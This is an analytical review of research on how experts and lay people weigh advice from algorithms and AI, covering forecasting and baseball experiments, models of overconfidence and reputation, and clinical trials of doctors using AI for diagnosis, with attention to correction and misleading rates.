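In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) go further and claim that professionals discount advice from algorithms and become less accurate as a result. Their fourth experiment compared 70 US national security professionals, most of them government employees or contractors, with 301 lay people from an online work platform. Participants guessed a man's weight from a photograph and estimated the probability of three events. They then saw advice labelled as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and could revise their answers. The numbers were the same under both labels, and the "algorithm" had averaged many people's estimates.

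Lay people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source. The two groups' final forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the professionals did worse than the lay people when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm.

The advice was badly wrong about one of the three events, although Logg and colleagues describe it as high quality. They graded forecasts with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no event is twice the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A score of 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and always answering 50% earns 0.5.

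| Event | Advice | Did it happen? | Brier score of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla delivers more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016 | 20% | No | 0.08 |
| A North American country, the EU or an EU member imposes sanctions over a cyberattack by the end of 2016 | 12% | Yes | 1.55 |
| The UK formally begins to leave the EU before July 2017 | 54% | Yes | 0.42 |

The advice scored 0.68 on average, which is worse than answering 50% every time. A person who started at 50% on all three questions would have ended up less accurate the more weight they gave to the advice. The advice could improve someone's average score only if their first forecasts had errors that it would correct, such as too much confidence that Tesla would reach its total. Lay people may well have made such errors, but this means that their better scores depended on their first forecasts as well as on their willingness to take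 advice.

With only three events, luck also matters a lot. Tesla fell short by 3,770 cars, and the sanctions came on December 29, two days before the deadline. If the sanctions had come a week later, the advice would have had an excellent average score of 0.18, and discounting it would have looked like a much worse mistake.

Logg and colleagues acknowledge that the two groups differed in more than expertise. All but three of the professionals were men, compared with about half of the lay people, and the professionals were seven years older on average. Two of the four questions, the man's weight and Tesla's deliveries, were outside the professionals' field, and the researchers included them because they expected both groups to feel equally inexpert. The main analysis of the weight of advice pooled all four questions, so superior knowledge cannot fully justify the low weight the professionals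 gave to advice. Something else about them, such as a professional habit of trusting their own judgment, may have contributed.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that these professionals gave advice little weight, but much weaker evidence that this made them less accurate. Logg and colleagues cite a similar finding from law, in which experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice than law students did when estimating verdicts.

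Lay people are also a poor standard for how much weight to give an algorithm. In another experiment with 671 participants, Logg and colleagues told some of them that the advice came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. If those estimates were independent and unbiased, their average would have 1/314 of the error variance of a single estimate, and the best weight would be above 0.99. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34, compared with 0.24 for advice from one randomly chosen person.

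### Sports fans who ignored the statistics

The professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment did not know how accurate the advice was. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen removed most of this uncertainty in *Factors influencing the use of a decision rule in a probabilistic task* (1986). Winston Sieck and Arkes later described that experiment in *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (2005).

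Participants first took a quiz on the rules of baseball. They then tried to pick which of three players had won the Most Valuable Player award in each of 19 years, using the players' batting statistics and their teams' positions in the standings. The researchers told them that they would pick the winner about 75% of the time if they always chose the player whose team had finished highest. People who did well on the quiz relied on this rule less and picked fewer winners than people who did badly, but they were more confident in their choices.

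This is a clearer case of excessive discounting than the forecasting experiment, because 19 choices are less subject to luck than three and participants knew how good the rule was. But a quiz on the rules of baseball does not measure the ability to pick award winners, so the high scorers may have had little or no advantage at the task and no good reason to rely on themselves more. The experiment suggests that people can overrate knowledge that is related to a task but of little use for it. It does not show how people behave when their knowledge does make them more accurate.

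People who know a lot about a sport may also differ from other people in ways that affect how they take advice. *The illusion of knowledge* avoids this problem by varying how much of their knowledge fans could use. Participants predicted the results of professional basketball games from each team's win record and the halftime score, and half also saw the teams' names. Seeing the names made basketball fans more confident, but it made participants less accurate, because they paid less attention to the statistics. One reason was that they tended to bet on familiar teams against the odds. This supports the idea that knowledge itself can lead people to neglect better evidence, at least when that knowledge adds little to the statistics.

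### Why people discount advice

Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own answers but not the reasons behind the advice, which makes their own answers seem better supported. Someone who knows more about a subject can think of more reasons and will therefore discount advice more. Yaniv considers this more plausible than vanity or a reluctance to back down, because the students answered in private, earned money for accuracy and did not have to justify themselves.

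The explanation fits the results, but Yaniv did not measure how many reasons the students could think of. The formula for the best weight also implies that better-informed students should discount advice more, even if they weigh the evidence perfectly, so the difference between Yaniv's two groups is weak evidence for unequal access to reasons. The result that needs explaining is that both groups gave advice less than the best weight.

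Ignorance about the advisor cannot be the whole explanation. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way dots were moving on a screen. Participants received advice from seven artificial advisors. Some were more accurate than the participant, some were less accurate, and some were better at judging when their own answers were right. The researchers then calculated the best possible use of the advice on each trial, given everything the participant could have known.

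Participants adjusted to the different advisors but still gave too much weight to their own judgment. This was true even in the second of the two experiments, where the researchers told them how accurate they and the advisor were. The losses were particularly large with better advisors. Unequal access to reasons could still play a part, since participants had seen the dots themselves but knew only the advisor's answer and stated confidence.

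Another possible cause is anchoring, or staying too close to the first number one has in mind. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists anchoring alongside unequal access to reasons and notes that both can operate at once. Anchoring may be especially strong in this kind of experiment because participants have to commit to a first answer. But it also affects novices, so it does not by itself explain why experts would discount advice more.

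#### Overconfidence

People may also discount advice because they overestimate their own accuracy. Sieck and Arkes tested this with 75 psychology students, who guessed whether people in a national survey favored legal suicide for the terminally ill. After 60 guesses, about half of the students saw a graph comparing their confidence with their accuracy. These students then answered questions about the graph from memory, including how far they should adjust their confidence. In a second round of guesses, all students could click a button to see a statistical equation's prediction, which was right about 77% of the time.

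Students who had received the feedback looked at the equation's prediction in 68% of cases, compared with 48% for the others. They also guessed correctly more often, in 68% of cases compared with 64%. Both groups would have done better by copying the equation every time. Students without feedback later estimated that they had been right in 61% of the cases where they went against the equation, but they had been right in about 25%.

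This is better evidence than a correlation between confidence and discounting, because the researchers changed what students knew about their own accuracy and then observed how much they used the equation. However, in an earlier experiment, Sieck and Arkes gave students a simpler form of the same feedback, and it had no effect on their confidence or their use of the equation.

Overconfidence explains why experts discount advice too much only if experts are more overconfident than novices. The baseball and basketball experiments suggest that they can be. Sieck and Arkes also mention a study of financial analysts in which the more confident analysts relied less on a forecasting aid. But they also cite evidence that expert bridge players judged their chances of winning a hand extremely well, while less experienced players were overconfident. Bridge players learn the result of every hand, while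 many professionals don't get such consistent feedback on their judgments.

#### Reputation

People may also reject advice they believe is right in order to look skilled. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, shows how this could happen even if everyone is rational. In the model, a worker predicts a yes-or-no outcome with an algorithm's help. Skilled workers are more accurate than the algorithm and unskilled workers are less accurate, but only the workers know which they are. The manager sees the algorithm's prediction, the worker's prediction and the outcome, and uses them to judge how likely the worker is to be skilled.

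Predictions would be most accurate if skilled workers relied on their own judgment and unskilled workers copied the algorithm. But then overruling the algorithm would prove that a worker was skilled, even if the worker's prediction turned out to be wrong, so every unskilled worker would want to overrule it too. Weitzner proves that this arrangement is therefore unstable. In the only stable outcome in which the manager can still learn something about skill from the predictions, skilled workers always give their own answer, and unskilled workers sometimes overrule the algorithm when they disagree with it.

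Workers who ignore an algorithm's advice can end up less accurate than the algorithm. In Weitzner's numerical example, unskilled workers are right 55% of the time on their own, the algorithm 60% and skilled workers 62%. When unskilled workers disagree with the algorithm, they follow it less than 2% of the time. If half of the workers are skilled, the group's predictions are right 58.5% of the time on average. Ideal use of the algorithm would raise this to 61%.

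Lagziel and Tsodikovich assume in their model that a doctor may gain more from disagreeing with an AI than from agreeing with it, and Weitzner's model gives one reason why. There is some evidence for the mechanism. Weitzner cites a study in which patients gave lower ratings to doctors who used computerized recommendations, and another in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overruled its recommendations. (The judges may simply have made mistakes.)

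The model does not directly explain why real experts would discount advice too much, because its skilled workers overrule the algorithm only when they should. Its unskilled workers overrule the algorithm too often, so the model could explain poor decisions by professionals who have the title of an expert but are less accurate than the algorithm. It cannot explain Yaniv's results, since no manager was watching the students. Hiding the algorithm's predictions from managers could separate reputation from the other causes. Under the model, overruling a prediction would then no longer signal skill, so workers who cared only about their reputation would have less reason to do it.

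### Whether to use advice, and then how much

Two quite different ways of using advice can produce the same average weight. A person with an average weight of 0.20 might always move a fifth of the way towards the advice or might ignore it in 60% of cases and move halfway in the other 40%. In Yaniv's first study, many individual weights were far from the average, with 58% at about 0.3 or less and 22% at about 0.7 or more.

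Vodrahalli and colleagues propose that people first decide whether to use advice at all (activation), then decide how much to change their answer (integration). The researchers counted an answer as activated if the participant moved the slider by at least 3.5% of its length after seeing the advice. They analyzed separately what predicted whether participants moved it and how their answers changed.

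Lay participants were more likely to respond to advice from the source they thought was better at the task, whether AI or people, but this belief had no clear effect on how much they changed their answers. Participants who were confident in their first answer were less likely to change it, and made smaller changes when they did.

The researchers asked 37 dermatologists to decide from photographs whether skin lesions needed a biopsy, to see whether experts behave similarly. Advice from an AI that was right 83% of the time raised their accuracy from 68% to 74%. They changed their answers in about 30% of cases. Dermatologists with more years in practice were less likely to respond to the advice, but when they did, they adjusted their answers about as much as their less experienced colleagues.

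This suggests that experience has more effect on whether doctors consider advice than on how they combine it with their own opinion. But the evidence is weak. With so few dermatologists, the effect of experience on whether they considered advice was only just statistically significant, and the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on how they combined it with their own opinion.

Adjusting slightly to all advice affects accuracy differently from adjusting more to only some of it, even when the average weight is the same. Suppose a person and an advisor are equally accurate and make independent errors. Moving a fifth of the way toward the advice every time reduces the person's average squared error by 32%. Ignoring the advice in a random 60% of cases and moving halfway toward it in the rest reduces that error by only 20%. An expert who uses advice only occasionally therefore needs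 to be good at recognizing when they need it.

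## Who accepts correct AI advice

When people choose between categories, such as whether or not a scan shows cancer, they cannot move part of the way towards the AI's answer. A person who is wrong either accepts the correction or does not, so the correction rate replaces the weight of advice as the measure. The national security professionals in Logg and colleagues' experiment gave numerical advice little weight, which suggests that experts might also have a low correction rate. Evidence from categorical choices weakly supports this, with some clear exceptions.

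### Endoscopists and Barrett's esophagus

Barrett's esophagus is a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, analyzed how 22 endoscopists used an AI that marked suspicious areas in videos of the condition. The researchers classed four as experts and 18 as non-experts, based on their years of assessing Barrett's esophagus and their experience treating the growths it causes. Even the non-experts averaged ten years in practice, compared with 15 for the experts. The doctors judged one block of 48 videos first without the AI and then with it, and another block of 48 in the reverse order.

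The paper reports each type of answer as a share of all decisions by both groups combined. Decisions in which non-experts stayed wrong despite correct advice make up 10.9% of the total, compared with 4.0% for experts. Because non-experts made almost three times as many decisions, these shares make experts look far more receptive than they do when the published counts are divided by each group's own opportunities to accept correct advice.

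| | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 509 of 752 (68%) | 201 of 282 (71%) |
| Wrong answers corrected when the AI was right | 70 of 183 (38%) | 16 of 57 (28%) |
| Right answers lost although the AI was right | 6 of 457 (1.3%) | 5 of 183 (2.7%) |
| Right answers lost when the AI was wrong | 15 of 52 (29%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Right with AI | 562 of 752 (75%) | 208 of 282 (74%) |

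The experts accepted fewer corrections, and their small lead over the non-experts disappeared. But the experts made so few errors that the ten-point gap in correction rates could easily be chance. The paper reports a significant difference between the groups (*p* = 0.042), but the test appears to compare only the answers that doctors changed when the AI was right. Five of the experts' 21 changes were for the worse, compared with six of the non-experts' 76.

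Roser and colleagues suggest that the experts' changes for the worse reflect algorithm aversion, a reluctance to trust automated advice. But five answers are very little evidence, and a doctor who watches the same video twice may change their mind for reasons unrelated to the AI. In interviews, the endoscopists often could not say why they had disregarded the AI's advice, except that it "did not feel right".

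The decision counts also do not match the stated group sizes. The total is exactly 47 decisions for each of the 22 doctors, but at that rate, 752 and 282 decisions would mean 16 non-experts and six experts. If two doctors moved between groups, the comparison is less clear than it looks.

### Tutors who ignored good advice

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found a larger difference in a simpler task. Participants read a tutor's response to a student and decided whether it was effective praise, which credits specific effort and not ability. The 47 "experts" were professionally trained tutors, and the 48 "novices" came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for online studies. After a short training module on praise, everyone judged 20 responses without AI and 80 with GPT-4's verdict, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time. The figures below are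 averages across four versions of the verdict with different explanations.

| | Tutors | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Errors on items the AI got right, without and with AI | 25% → 18% | 22% → 11% |
| Errors on items the AI got wrong, without and with AI | 52% → 70% | 54% → 80% |

Without AI, the tutors did no better than the novices, so they did not gain less because they had fewer errors to correct. On items that the AI got right, its advice removed about 28% of the tutors' errors and 52% of the novices'. These are net changes and not true correction rates, because participants did not give a first answer before seeing the advice. The novices followed the AI more, scored higher overall and made more errors when it was wrong. (The difference between the groups in total gain, two points against four, could be chance.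 The difference in errors when the AI was right is much more secure.)

The tutors were more cautious than the novices but no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, tutors lost about 37% of the right answers they would otherwise have given, and novices lost 56%. In both groups, wrong advice changed answers at least as readily as correct advice did. A likely reason is that the AI's errors fell on items that people also found hard, so they were less confident about rejecting its advice.

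Knowledge probably didn't make the tutors reject advice. Although they worked as tutors, they knew no more about this task than non-tutors who had just read the same guidelines. They were also younger, with an average age of 22 compared with 39. They may have overrated what they knew, like the baseball fans who overruled a good statistical rule.

### A quiz competition

For *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), Gor, Sung and colleagues recruited 23 experienced trivia players for a tournament. The players formed nine teams and drafted AI teammates from a pool of 16. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw two AIs' answers with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 43% of the time, and their final answers were right 82% of the time. An AI picked at random was right 59% of the time. Copying the correct AI answer whenever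 at least one of the two AIs had it would have made the teams right only 78% of the time.

Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to be corrected and were misled 1.7% of the time, and conclude that experts lean towards under-reliance. Both percentages depend heavily on what the researchers counted. A team missed an opportunity if it kept a wrong answer when at least one AI had the right one, but not if it switched to the other AI's wrong answer. Teams were unsure of their first answer in 820 of the 998 opportunities, and missed only 1.1% of those. When they were confident in a wrong answer, they missed 16.9%.

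Teams gave up a right answer in only 1.7% of cases, partly because at least one AI agreed with them in 604 of the 666 cases. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up the right answer in eight of 62 cases, or 12.9%. Missed corrections outnumbered misled answers, about 39 to 11, mainly because teams had many more chances to be corrected than to be misled. Based on the rates alone, it is hard to call these players too skeptical.

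Teams most often kept a wrong answer when one AI gave the same wrong answer and the other gave the right one. They did so in 20 of 31 such cases. A second advisor can therefore make it easier for a team to dismiss a correction.

The evidence on skill is mixed. Gor and colleagues report a calibration gap of 8% for high-skill players and 22% for low-skill players, which suggests that better players were better at judging when to rely on the AI. But a team's skill at answering questions did not predict how well it used AI. Mid-skill teams best balanced accepting the AI's corrections with avoiding its mistakes, while one strong team missed many corrections and one weak team was often misled. Nine teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and none was made up of novices.

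### Doctors with language models

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of doctors using a language model, found almost no benefit. In late 2023, 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and half had only the usual sources. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning and proposed next steps as well as the final diagnosis. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The estimated gain from access to GPT-4 was 0.5 points for attendings, who have finished their training, and 3 points for residents, but neither was distinguishable from zero.

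Several other randomized trials of open-ended diagnostic reasoning have followed, and most have found a clear benefit, although Sánchez still describes this one as the only one. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 clinicians the same six cases and used the same scoring. They customized GPT-4 to make its own assessment, compare it with the clinician's and critique both. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they saw it second, compared with 75% before any AI advice. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly higher than the clinicians' scores with it. The design probably helped, but these clinicians were also more used to language models than those in the earlier trial.

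When clinicians entered their own answers first, the AI's list, which was supposed to be independent, contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor who starts with the wrong diagnosis may therefore get a weaker correction, because the doctor's answers have influenced the AI's.

Two trials from 2026 recorded a first answer for each case, so they show how often people corrected a wrong answer after correct AI advice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists, difficult cases with no answer options. When a first answer was wrong and GPT-5 was right, the doctors corrected 85 of 178 answers, or 48%. Wrong advice led them to abandon only one of 69 right answers,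 though the 69 seem to include cases in which GPT-5 agreed with the doctor.

First answers in the AI group were right 25% of the time, compared with 37% in the group without AI. The doctors may have put less effort into a first answer when they knew they would get AI advice. If so, in some of the 85 corrections they fixed mistakes they would not have made on their own.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians on multiple-choice questions about skin disease. The AI supplied passages from guidelines and textbooks along with its answer. The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of the 171 cases in which they had been wrong (64%), and gave up a right answer for wrong advice in 17 of 48 cases (35%). The counts imply that the AI was right 87.5% of the time.

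| Trial | What the score measures | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | Diagnostic reasoning | 75% | 82–85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | Correct diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Multiple-choice answers | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

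Doctors with AI did not beat the AI alone in any of these trials, and only in Everett and colleagues' trial was the gap small enough to be plausibly due to chance. The pattern is similar for treatment decisions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to care for patients, some using GPT-4 and some not. Those with GPT-4 scored higher but took longer, and according to *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions, they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone.

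Seniority made little measurable difference. Years of experience did not affect the results in Everett and colleagues' trial, and Chanda and colleagues found gains at every level of experience. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, randomly assigned physicians to diagnose rare diseases using either internet search alone or internet search and a specialized model. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was 28% with search alone and 49% with the model, and the benefit did not vary detectably with experience. It did not vary detectably in the nephrology trial either, but Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their study was too small to rule out a difference, and the same is probably true of the other studies.

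Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases, which summarize the relevant facts. A trial in 16 Kenyan primary care facilities instead tested an AI tool during real visits. According to ReachMD's *Generative AI Decision Support in Kenyan Primary Care Trial* (2026), clinicians with the tool wrote better treatment plans, but the share of patients whose treatment failed within 14 days did not change significantly.

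### Fewer errors or fewer corrections

Experts can gain less from correct advice because they make fewer errors, which leaves the AI less to correct, or because they accept fewer corrections of the errors they do make. Only the second reason could be a fault in how they use advice.

Experts may benefit less from correct advice because they have fewer chances to be corrected or because they accept fewer of the corrections offered. Separating these effects requires a correction rate for each group, and only the Barrett's study reports separate counts for experts and non-experts. After correct advice, non-experts corrected 9.3 answers per 100 decisions and experts corrected 5.7. Experts would have corrected 7.7 if they had accepted corrections as readily as non-experts. Fewer chances to be corrected therefore explain a little under half of the difference, and the experts' lower correction rate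 explains the rest. That rate is uncertain, so the true split could be very different.

The tutoring study separates the two explanations by comparing groups that were equally accurate without AI, so a difference in the number of errors cannot explain why tutors benefited less. Chanda and colleagues and Bentegeac and colleagues recorded the data needed to separate the explanations but report correction rates only for all doctors together. The trials by Goh and colleagues and Everett and colleagues report overall scores, which combine the two effects.

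Comparing accuracy before and after advice can at least show how much room each group had to improve. In *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a study of stroke care, non-specialists' accuracy on treatment decisions rose from 60% to 85%, while expert specialists had no significant gain. The paper attributes the experts' result to a ceiling effect, meaning they were already so accurate that they had little room to improve. That may be right, but the result would be the same if the experts rarely corrected their mistakes after getting advice.

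*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* provides evidence against the idea that experts resist correction. With AI advice, diagnostic accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among intermediate physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior physicians. The senior group gained slightly fewer points, but its errors fell by about 60%, compared with 46% for the intermediate group. Either the senior physicians were more willing to accept corrections, or the AI was right on a larger share of the cases they got wrong.

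Even a true correction rate can make experts look more stubborn than they are. Experts get the easy cases right, so their errors tend to be on hard cases, where correct advice may look no more convincing than wrong advice. Novices also make errors on easy cases, where the right answer is obvious once someone points it out. A fair test would compare the two groups on cases that both got wrong.

### The price of caution

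Catching wrong advice may mean rejecting some correct advice too, and experts might be right to accept that tradeoff if it protects enough of their own right answers.

How much this protection is worth depends on who is usually right when the person and the AI disagree. In the Barrett's study, the AI was right in 78% of its disagreements with non-experts and in 76% of its disagreements with experts. An expert who could not tell good advice from bad would have done best to follow it every time, which would have given an accuracy of 85% instead of 74%. The experts' caution does not seem to have bought them any protection either, because wrong advice misled both groups at almost the same rate. (With only 18 chances to mislead an expert, this is a rough estimate.)

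Per 100 items with AI advice, the more cautious tutors made about two fewer errors than the novices when the AI was wrong, but about six more when it was right. If their responses had stayed the same, the tutors would have made fewer errors overall only with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

The dermatology trial allows a similar calculation for doctors who could tell correct advice from wrong advice. They were nearly twice as likely to accept correct advice as to be misled by wrong advice. If they had copied the AI every time, they would have lost 31 right answers but gained 67, mostly in cases where they had rejected good corrections. The doctors never learned whether a recommendation had been right, so they could not have known that they would have scored higher by copying.

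Caution worked better against wrong advice in the nephrology trial, where such advice led doctors to abandon only one right answer. But they also left 93 errors uncorrected, and copying GPT-5 would have given 77% accuracy instead of 58%. The quiz teams are the clearest case in which people's judgment helped more than it hurt. Their advantage came largely from choosing well between the two AIs' answers, and only 7.7% of their final answers differed from both.

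These sums count every error as equally bad, which doctors cannot do. An endoscopist who ignores a true alarm may miss an early cancer, which is worse than doing a needless biopsy after a false one. Experts could therefore reasonably accept warnings of cancer more readily than reassurance. Roser and colleagues' counts combine warnings with reassurance, so they cannot show whether the experts did this.

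## Who catches wrong AI advice

Rejecting advice helps only when the advice is wrong, so the value of an expert's caution depends on how well the expert recognizes the AI's errors. To catch an error, a person usually needs their own answer, a reason to doubt the AI's answer, and enough confidence to overrule it.

Domain knowledge helps people catch wrong AI advice mainly by giving them their own answer to compare it with. A radiologist who can read a scan without help has such an answer, while a first-year student may have only the AI's. Experts also have some reasons for doubt because they know the usual traps in their subject, such as the vessel loops that the Munich software mistook for aneurysms. Other reasons come from knowing about AI, for example that a system can do well on its developers' test images and badly on images from another hospital. An excellent doctor may not know this.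 Confidence to overrule an AI tends to grow with knowledge, but it also depends on what happens to people who do so and turn out to be wrong.

On yes-or-no questions, a person's accuracy on the cases that the AI gets wrong is

*q*(1 − *m*)

Here *q* is the person's unaided accuracy on those same cases and *m* is the misleading rate. (As before, this assumes that people keep an answer that the AI shares.) An expert may outscore a novice on these cases solely because the expert's *q* is higher, an advantage the expert would have without any AI. The expert is harder to mislead only if *m* is lower. Even a low *m* may reflect a general reluctance to take advice. This seems to have been true of the tutors who judged praise, since they also rejected more of the correct advice.

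### Experience and wrong suggestions

Three of the best-known experiments on wrong medical advice date from 2020 to 2023, before today's AI systems. In two of them, the researchers made up the AI's advice.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying what a breast image shows. The radiologists saw a suggested category with each mammogram, supposedly from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

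| Readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was correct | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The middle column shows accuracy on mammograms with a correct suggestion, as the journal's press release, RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), confirms. If these were unaided scores, wrong suggestions would have made the inexperienced readers lose three-quarters of their right answers and the very experienced readers lose 45%. But correct suggestions probably raised these scores, perhaps most for the inexperienced readers, so the true losses could be much smaller.

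The missing baseline also makes it harder to explain the gap between the inexperienced and the very experienced readers. If both groups would have rated 60% of the 12 mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions made the inexperienced readers lose about two-thirds of their right answers and the very experienced readers about a quarter. But the scores would be the same if the groups' unaided accuracy was 36% and 83% and each group lost 45% of its right answers. (BI-RADS has more than two categories, so the formula is only approximate here.) Such a wide gap in unaided skill seems unlikely, so the very experienced readers probably did resist wrong suggestions better, by an unknown amount.

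Moderate experience did not help much. Moderately experienced readers correctly rated about three of the 12 mammograms that came with wrong AI suggestions, compared with two or three for inexperienced readers and five or six for very experienced readers. The very experienced readers had practiced for more than 15 years on average, but they still rated more of these mammograms incorrectly than correctly.

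Dratsch and colleagues also found that inexperienced readers were more easily drawn towards a category that was too high. Inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced ones. Errors in this direction lead to unnecessary follow-up. The Munich residents made the same kind of error when they recommended more follow-up scans in response to the software's false alarms.

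False reassurance can be more dangerous, because it may stop a person from looking. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking experiment in which radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. They also fixed their gaze less often and for less time in these cases. This suggests that wrong advice can prevent people from forming an independent answer, and experts can't apply their knowledge to a tumor they don't look at.

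#### Specialists and other doctors

The largest comparison of experts with less specialized doctors is *Do as AI say* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2021), which recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. These physicians often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight cases from an X-ray, a short description of the patient and a piece of advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts wrote all of the advice, but half of the doctors read that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

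| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in both cases with inaccurate advice | 28% | 42% |
| Right in both cases with inaccurate advice | 28% | 17% |

The groups are large enough that these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. Together, the figures imply that radiologists were right in about 50% of the cases with inaccurate advice and the other physicians in about 38%.

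But the radiologists also did better when the advice was accurate. They led the other physicians by about 15 points with accurate advice and 13 points with inaccurate advice. Radiologists scored about 40 points higher with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians scored about 38 points higher. So although the radiologists knew more about chest X-rays, their scores depended just as much on the quality of the advice. Hard cases cannot explain why scores were lower with inaccurate advice, because the researchers chose at random which X-rays each doctor would see with it.

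The experiment also showed that doctors can doubt advice without overruling it. Both groups rated inaccurate advice lower in quality, the radiologists by 1.00 point and the other physicians by only 0.40. The radiologists were thus better at sensing that something was wrong, but many of them still gave the wrong diagnosis. Gaube and colleagues note that doctors who relied on inaccurate advice tended to be less confident in their diagnoses.

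In two cases, doctors did much worse with inaccurate advice than with accurate advice. The abnormality in these cases was behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where radiologists know that people often miss things, so a doctor who knew to check there had a way to catch the error. A third case was hard whatever the advice, partly because overlapping ribs can look like a nodule, and a fourth was fairly easy even with inaccurate advice.

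Labeling advice as coming from an AI made no clear difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated advice as worse when they thought it came from an AI, but they were just as likely to be misled by it. So some of what researchers call automation bias may be a tendency to follow any advice received before forming an opinion.

Gaube and colleagues did not collect unaided diagnoses either, so the 40-point gap combines the benefit of accurate advice with the harm of inaccurate advice. None of the characteristics they measured, including years of experience, predicted which doctors would be misled.

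#### Good and faulty advice on skin cancer

The third of these early experiments used a real AI, a neural network that classified photographs of skin lesions. *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) compared several ways of showing its output to clinicians. HealthExec, a health-industry news site, reports that 302 people from 41 countries took part, just over half of them board-certified dermatologists and most of the others residents or general practitioners. When participants saw the probability the AI assigned to each possible diagnosis, their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%.

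The least experienced clinicians gained the most from AI advice and were quicker to change their first diagnosis. Tschandl and colleagues then tested faulty AI advice and found that it could mislead clinicians at every level, even experts. Expertise therefore does not give complete protection. The finding does not show whether experts gave up fewer correct diagnoses than beginners, which would better measure how much their knowledge helped.

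In the more recent *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians diagnosed skin lesions with and without help from PanDerm, a model that analyzes skin images. Accuracy again rose with AI help, by 17 points among the least competent clinicians, 12 among the middle group and 6 among the most competent. These figures combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so they do not show how well each group resisted wrong advice.

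### Right answers lost to wrong advice

Four experiments that included both a less expert group and a more expert one also collected answers given without AI advice, so we can estimate how many right answers each group lost when the AI was wrong.

| Experiment | Less expert group | More expert group |
|---|---|---|
| Aneurysms (Kim and colleagues) | Residents: 63% | Neuroradiologists: 0% |
| Bone X-rays (*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*) | Students: 16% | Qualified radiographers: 6% |
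| Barrett's esophagus (Roser and colleagues) | Non-experts: 29% | Experts: 28% |
| Effective praise (Chen and colleagues) | Recruits from Prolific: 56% | Tutors: 37% |

Only the percentages for Barrett's esophagus are actual misleading rates. The others are net losses, which leave out right answers that a group lost on some cases but made up for on others. For aneurysms, a right answer means a rating of "certainly free of an aneurysm."

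The more expert group lost a smaller share in three of the four experiments. However, the tutors knew no more about the task than the people they were compared with, so their result is evidence about caution, not knowledge. The Barrett's experiment found almost no difference, though the experts' figure is based on very few answers. The aneurysm experiment found by far the largest difference, but it had only three readers in each group. Its board-certified radiologists, the middle group in expertise, lost a share between those of the other two groups. Their confident all-clears dropped from 18 of 30 to 14.

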